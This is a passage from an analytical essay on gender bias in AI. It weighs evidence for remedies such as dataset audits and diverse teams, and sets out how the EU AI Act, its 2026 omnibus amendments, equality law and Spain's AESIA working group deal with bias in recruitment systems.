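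| The programmer's gender, ethnicity or score on an implicit bias test | No evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low implicit bias wrote less biased code |

This counts against the claim that hiring women will by itself reduce bias, and it supports the dataset audits that Fernández also recommends. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

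Diversity did help in another way. Two men's programs tended to make the same errors, while a man's and a woman's tended to make different ones, which partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged the predictions. If two programs have errors of equal variance σ² and correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore leaves the variance unchanged if the errors are identical (r = 1) and halves it if they are uncorrelated (r = 0). But more accurate predictions are not necessarily fairer. If both programs underrate women by five points because of the same faulty data, their average will too.

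The experiment also did not test the benefit Fernández has in mind. Her example of the all-male team that forgot pregnant drivers is about what a team thinks to build and test. Cowgill and colleagues fixed the task, the data and the goal in advance, and the engineers worked alone, so nobody could object that the company was predicting the wrong thing. The "teams" were only averages of separate programs. Diversity could still matter a great deal at the planning stage, but the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

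Medical research offers evidence closer to her argument. Mathias Wullum Nielsen, Schiebinger and colleagues examined more than 1.5 million medical papers in 2017 and found that those with more women among their authors were more likely to analyse sex and gender. The link held after they adjusted for country, disease and research area. This fits the idea that women notice questions that men overlook, but the researchers also thought women might be entering fields that already took sex and gender seriously (Medical Xpress, 2017). Nielsen said that more attention to the subject "might draw more women into the research". A third possibility is that some universities both hire more women and encourage this kind of analysis. Adjusting for research area reduces these problems but cannot remove them, because scientists also choose their questions and colleagues within an area.

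Publishing an analysis also does not in itself change a product. The European Commission's *She Figures 2024* (2025) includes an article on women in research teams and the later use of their discoveries in business and policy, and describes research on this question as limited. Advocates often cite financial results instead. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, for instance, repeats a McKinsey finding that companies in the top quarter for gender diversity on executive teams were 39% more likely to outperform financially than those in the bottom quarter. However, this may be because successful companies find it easier to recruit women, and a profitable product can still be biased.

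### Whose knowledge, and whose authority

Women do not share a single viewpoint, so a few female engineers cannot represent all the women who will use a system. A team of lighter-skinned women could have overlooked the failures that Gender Shades exposed just as easily as a team of men. In Fernández Álvarez and colleagues' conversation, she acknowledges that there is more than one way to be a woman, and she bases her argument for diverse teams on life experience in general. That makes the remedy more plausible but harder to carry out, because a small team cannot include every relevant experience.

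People who notice a problem also need the power to act on it. Fernández says Google dismissed Gebru because she wanted to publish research on AI's biases and environmental impact that conflicted with the company's business model. If so, the case is also a reason not to rely on diverse teams, because Gebru's expertise did not protect her when Google disliked her findings.

Gendered Innovations' *Machine Learning*, a case study that draws on work by Schiebinger and James Zou, offers a partial answer. It recommends teams that include people from different social groups and combine computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and specialists in medicine and gender. Individual women would then have less of the responsibility for spotting bias. At the engineering company that wanted to rank job applicants, an employment lawyer of any gender could have pointed out that counting years of unbroken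 service penalises people who take parental leave. The case study also states that such diversity leads to creativity and innovation, but it cites Nielsen's analysis of medical papers, which did not measure either one.

Its other proposal is to teach social questions in the core computing courses, alongside introductory algorithms, for undergraduates and graduates. A core course also reaches the men who will hold most of the engineering jobs for years to come, whereas an optional ethics course would mostly attract students who already care. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias. Most of the others ignored it, so students would probably need to practise on real data and have their corrections graded. Once employed, they will also need a manager who allows time for that work and will delay a release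 when they find a fault.

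## How far EU policy has adopted the remedies

Managers have a stronger reason to delay a biased product if the law bans its sale or a grant depends on fixing the bias. The EU has made only one of Fernández's four remedies, dataset audits, a legal duty. That duty covers only some AI systems and begins in December 2027.

| Remedy | Main EU measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset audits | Article 10 of the AI Act | Legal duty for high-risk systems |
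| Sex and gender analysis | Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme | Part of the score in grant competitions |
| Diverse teams | Article 95 of the AI Act | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| More women in STEM | Targets for 2030 | No duty on companies |

### The 2019 guidelines

EU policy on bias in AI began as advice. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The experts defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust enough not to cause harm by accident. They listed seven requirements for it, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness".

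Under that heading they advised developers to remove discriminatory bias when collecting data, where possible, and encouraged companies to hire people from diverse backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. They also advised developers to consult the people a system affects and to keep asking for feedback after its release. The engineering company that wants to rank job applicants could, for example, interview its female technicians before deciding what the model should predict.

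Before the EU passed the AI Act in 2024, companies faced no penalty for ignoring Fernández Álvarez's remedies. The Act made the advice on data binding but left the advice on teams voluntary.

### Gender analysis as a condition of research money

Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of about €95.5 billion, comes closest to requiring sex and gender analysis. In most of its competitions, applicants must explain how sex and gender bear on the content of their research, unless the call states that the question does not apply. Evaluators judge the answer under "excellence", one of three criteria worth up to five points each. This criterion also covers the project's goals, methods and open science plans, so a proposal that ignores gender can lose marks and still win a grant, although half a point can decide the outcome when many good proposals compete.

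Two further rules concern who does the research. Universities, research organisations and public bodies need a gender equality plan to receive funding. Private companies, which build most commercial AI, do not need one. When proposals tie, the balance of women and men among the named researchers can help decide between them.

The policy review "Gendered Innovations 2" offers applicants methods and case studies for this kind of analysis, but it has no legal force. Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment similar to the civil rights assessment that the review's experts wanted. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. Lenders and some insurers have the same duty. A private engineering company that uses software to rank job applicants does not, so it doesn't have to check beforehand whom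 the software may exclude.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034, with a budget of €175 billion. The current scoring rule is in both the programme's founding law and the documents that the Commission issues for each round of competitions, so a general commitment to gender equality in the next founding law would not be enough to preserve it.

### The duty to examine data

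The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others have a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment. The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* gives automated tools for matching and ranking candidates as an example. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but the Commission explains that a tool does not qualify if its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026), the rules also cover targeted job advertising, where a biased system can exclude women before they apply.

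Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system. The engineering company is both if it trains its own model on past applications.

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the rule on data, which requires providers to examine their training data and test sets for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The rule specifically includes cases where a system's output influences its later input, as a skewed ranking can.

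Article 10 also covers some of the questions in sex and gender analysis. Providers must have proper practices for design choices, labelling and assumptions about what the data measure. The engineering company would have to justify using years of unbroken service as a measure of a good technician. Under Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, labels too should be relevant and representative, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. In this case the labels are the managers' past decisions.

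The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This does not guarantee enough women to test for a gap between women and men. Suppose 40 of a company's 1,000 applicants are women. A test set with the same numbers of women and men would be representative, but if half of each group passes, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for men and 15 for women. The company could not detect a gap of 4.8 points, the size that the PNAS study found in occupations with few women. To do so, it would need more women in the test set than among its applicants.

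Article 10 does not specify a fairness measure, a maximum gap between groups or which groups to compare. A provider could check for gender bias and ethnic bias separately, miss an intersectional bias, and still argue that it had taken appropriate measures. Technical standards may settle some of these questions, but they are late.

Another article, on human oversight, deals with the automation bias that Fernández describes. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. This is more than most recruiters get now, although awareness alone may not change how they use a ranking.

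### What the digital omnibus changed

The delay in standards is one reason the EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The European Commission proposed the changes in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025 and known as the digital omnibus on AI. The final version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for recruitment tools were due to start.

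Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For high-risk systems in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new copies. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, but private employers have no such deadline. A vendor could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting Article 10. Frequent updates may end the exemption sooner, depending on which changes the authorities consider significant.

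The omnibus also changed the rules on using sensitive data to find bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. The Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but creates no duty to look for bias. The Commission had wanted to allow this processing whenever it was necessary, but according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), legislators restored the test of "strict necessity".

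Under that test, a company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also limit reuse, control access, record its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It may not let other parties see the data, which seems to rule out simply handing them to an outside auditor.

The law makes it harder to check for intersectional bias than for gender bias alone. Gender is not a special category of personal data, so the engineering company can compare women with men under the ordinary data protection rules. To compare darker-skinned women with other applicants, it would probably need data on ethnicity, which is a special category, and would have to meet all the conditions of Article 4a.

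Another amendment may matter more to companies that rent a language model. A company that adapts a general-purpose AI system to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then tell the company about known limitations and failures and give it technical access for testing. This could partly make up for the company not being able to inspect the training data. But the vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so the company should read the terms of use first.

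The omnibus weakened the rule on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any individual's level, so a company could comply by running an ineffective course.

### Why diverse teams remain voluntary

Article 95 of the Act says voluntary codes of conduct may aim to make development teams diverse, consult the people affected and prevent harm to gender equality. The Commission's AI Office and the member states must facilitate these codes on the basis of clear objectives, according to RGPD's *Article 95*. The omnibus changed only the article's paragraph on the needs of smaller companies, so the EU's position on diverse teams is much the same as in 2019.

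Fernández argues that a shortage of women makes digital tools less reliable. If so, it is odd that the EU regulates data but leaves team diversity voluntary. The evidence is stronger for better data than for diverse teams, which makes the difference easier to defend. Rules on data are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask for a dataset's records but cannot easily tell whether a team of four men and one woman is diverse enough.

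A strict quota would face legal limits too, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled against giving women automatic priority over equally qualified men. Some requirements are still possible. A 2022 directive set large listed companies a target of 40% of non-executive directors from the under-represented sex by mid-2026, or 33% of all directors. A similar target would be harder to apply to engineers, because board members are few and publicly known, while engineers move between projects and suppliers may do much of the work. Requiring providers to record whom they consulted and what they changed as a result would be more practical, and would test Fernández's argument more directly than a headcount.

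The EU relies on targets to bring more women into STEM. It aims to have 20 million ICT specialists by 2030 and has promised to promote women's access to the field. In March 2025 the Commission also proposed that women make up at least 40% of STEM students in higher education by 2030. National governments control their own school and university systems, so the EU can fund and encourage them but cannot impose a common policy.

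### The feminist criticism and existing equality law

Some legal scholars think stronger duties on data would not be enough. Karagianni (2025), in *Gender in a stereo-(gender)typical EU AI law*, argues that the AI Act treats bias as a technical fault when its causes lie in unequal power. At the engineering company, for instance, correcting the ranking would not change the working hours, the promotion rules or the managers' authority. Karagianni wants intersectional gender audits and diverse teams to be compulsory, and thinks the Act relies too much on companies policing themselves.

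The wording of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives Fernández Álvarez some support. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act through a Gender Lens* (2025), written for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Karagianni counts only three references to "gender equality" in the Act, two in the preamble and one in Article 95. She says the term was missing from early drafts largely because Poland opposed it. The Act does not mention transgender, non-binary or intersex people.

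Karagianni also objects that the Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or sexual orientation, but omits gender. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended including it. Software that classifies faces by gender probably counts as high-risk instead, so its provider will have to examine the data. Examining the data would not help non-binary people if the software has no label for them.

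EU equality law already applies to decisions made with software, so the AI Act arguably does not need to provide the same protections. Directive 2006/54 prohibits sex discrimination in employment, and Directive 2004/113 prohibits it in access to goods and services, with some exceptions. Both cover indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification, and the applicant does not have to prove intent. If a hiring model marks down career breaks and this mostly affects women, the employer may have to justify the practice even if the model never received anyone's gender.

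One of Karagianni's own examples supports this reply. In December 2020, more than three years before the AI Act existed, an Italian court found that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders was discriminatory. The system lowered the ranking of riders who missed a shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead, whether they were ill, on strike or simply absent.

Equality law works less well when victims cannot see the pattern of discrimination. Riders knew the rule about cancellations, but rejected applicants rarely know how a model scored everyone else. Galina Meister, a software developer, suspected that a German company had discriminated against her, and her case reached the Court of Justice. In 2012 the court ruled that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else, although its refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence in her favour. Under the AI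 Act, rejected applicants will be able to ask what role a high-risk system played in the decision, but explaining one decision will not reveal a gap between groups.

EU law is also weak on intersectional bias. In 2016 the Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination based on a combination of age and sexual orientation when neither ground was sufficient alone. Karagianni's criticism still holds on this point, despite the reply. A 2023 directive recognises intersectional discrimination, but it covers pay rather than selection.

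Karagianni also called for the Act to address sexualised deepfakes made without consent. The omnibus has since added a ban on AI systems designed to produce them, and on systems that foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Spain's supervisor and the "Women and AI" group

Public equality bodies can look for patterns that individual applicants cannot see. Article 77 of the Act lets them obtain a system's documentation through the market supervisor. Spain's equality body for women, the Institute for Women, signed an agreement with the country's supervisor, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), on 4 March 2026 (BOE, *Resolución de 10 de abril de 2026, de la Subsecretaría*, 2026). AESIA promises to alert the Institute to high-risk systems that may discriminate between women and men, share documents, and arrange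 technical tests if the documents are not enough. Few such documents will exist for recruitment tools until December 2027, when providers have to produce them.

The agreement also allows the Institute to help lead working groups in AESIA's Ideas Lab, a forum of outside experts. Fernández belongs to one of these groups, "Women and AI", according to the University of Deusto's *Deusto takes part in the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial* (2026). The group's task is to help eliminate gender bias in AI systems and to tackle gender-based violence committed using technology. It can recommend policies, but AESIA and the Institute still make the decisions about companies.

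AESIA's *The Laboratory* gives the group's starting date as 9 April 2026 and says that the group's conclusions will be published in reports. The Lab's advisory committee reviewed the group's progress and the experts' proposals on 30 June, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (2026), which does not describe the proposals. The group does not appear to have published a report by early December 2026. It has a year left to advise providers on which groups of people to compare and which fairness measure to use in recruitment before they must comply with Article 10.
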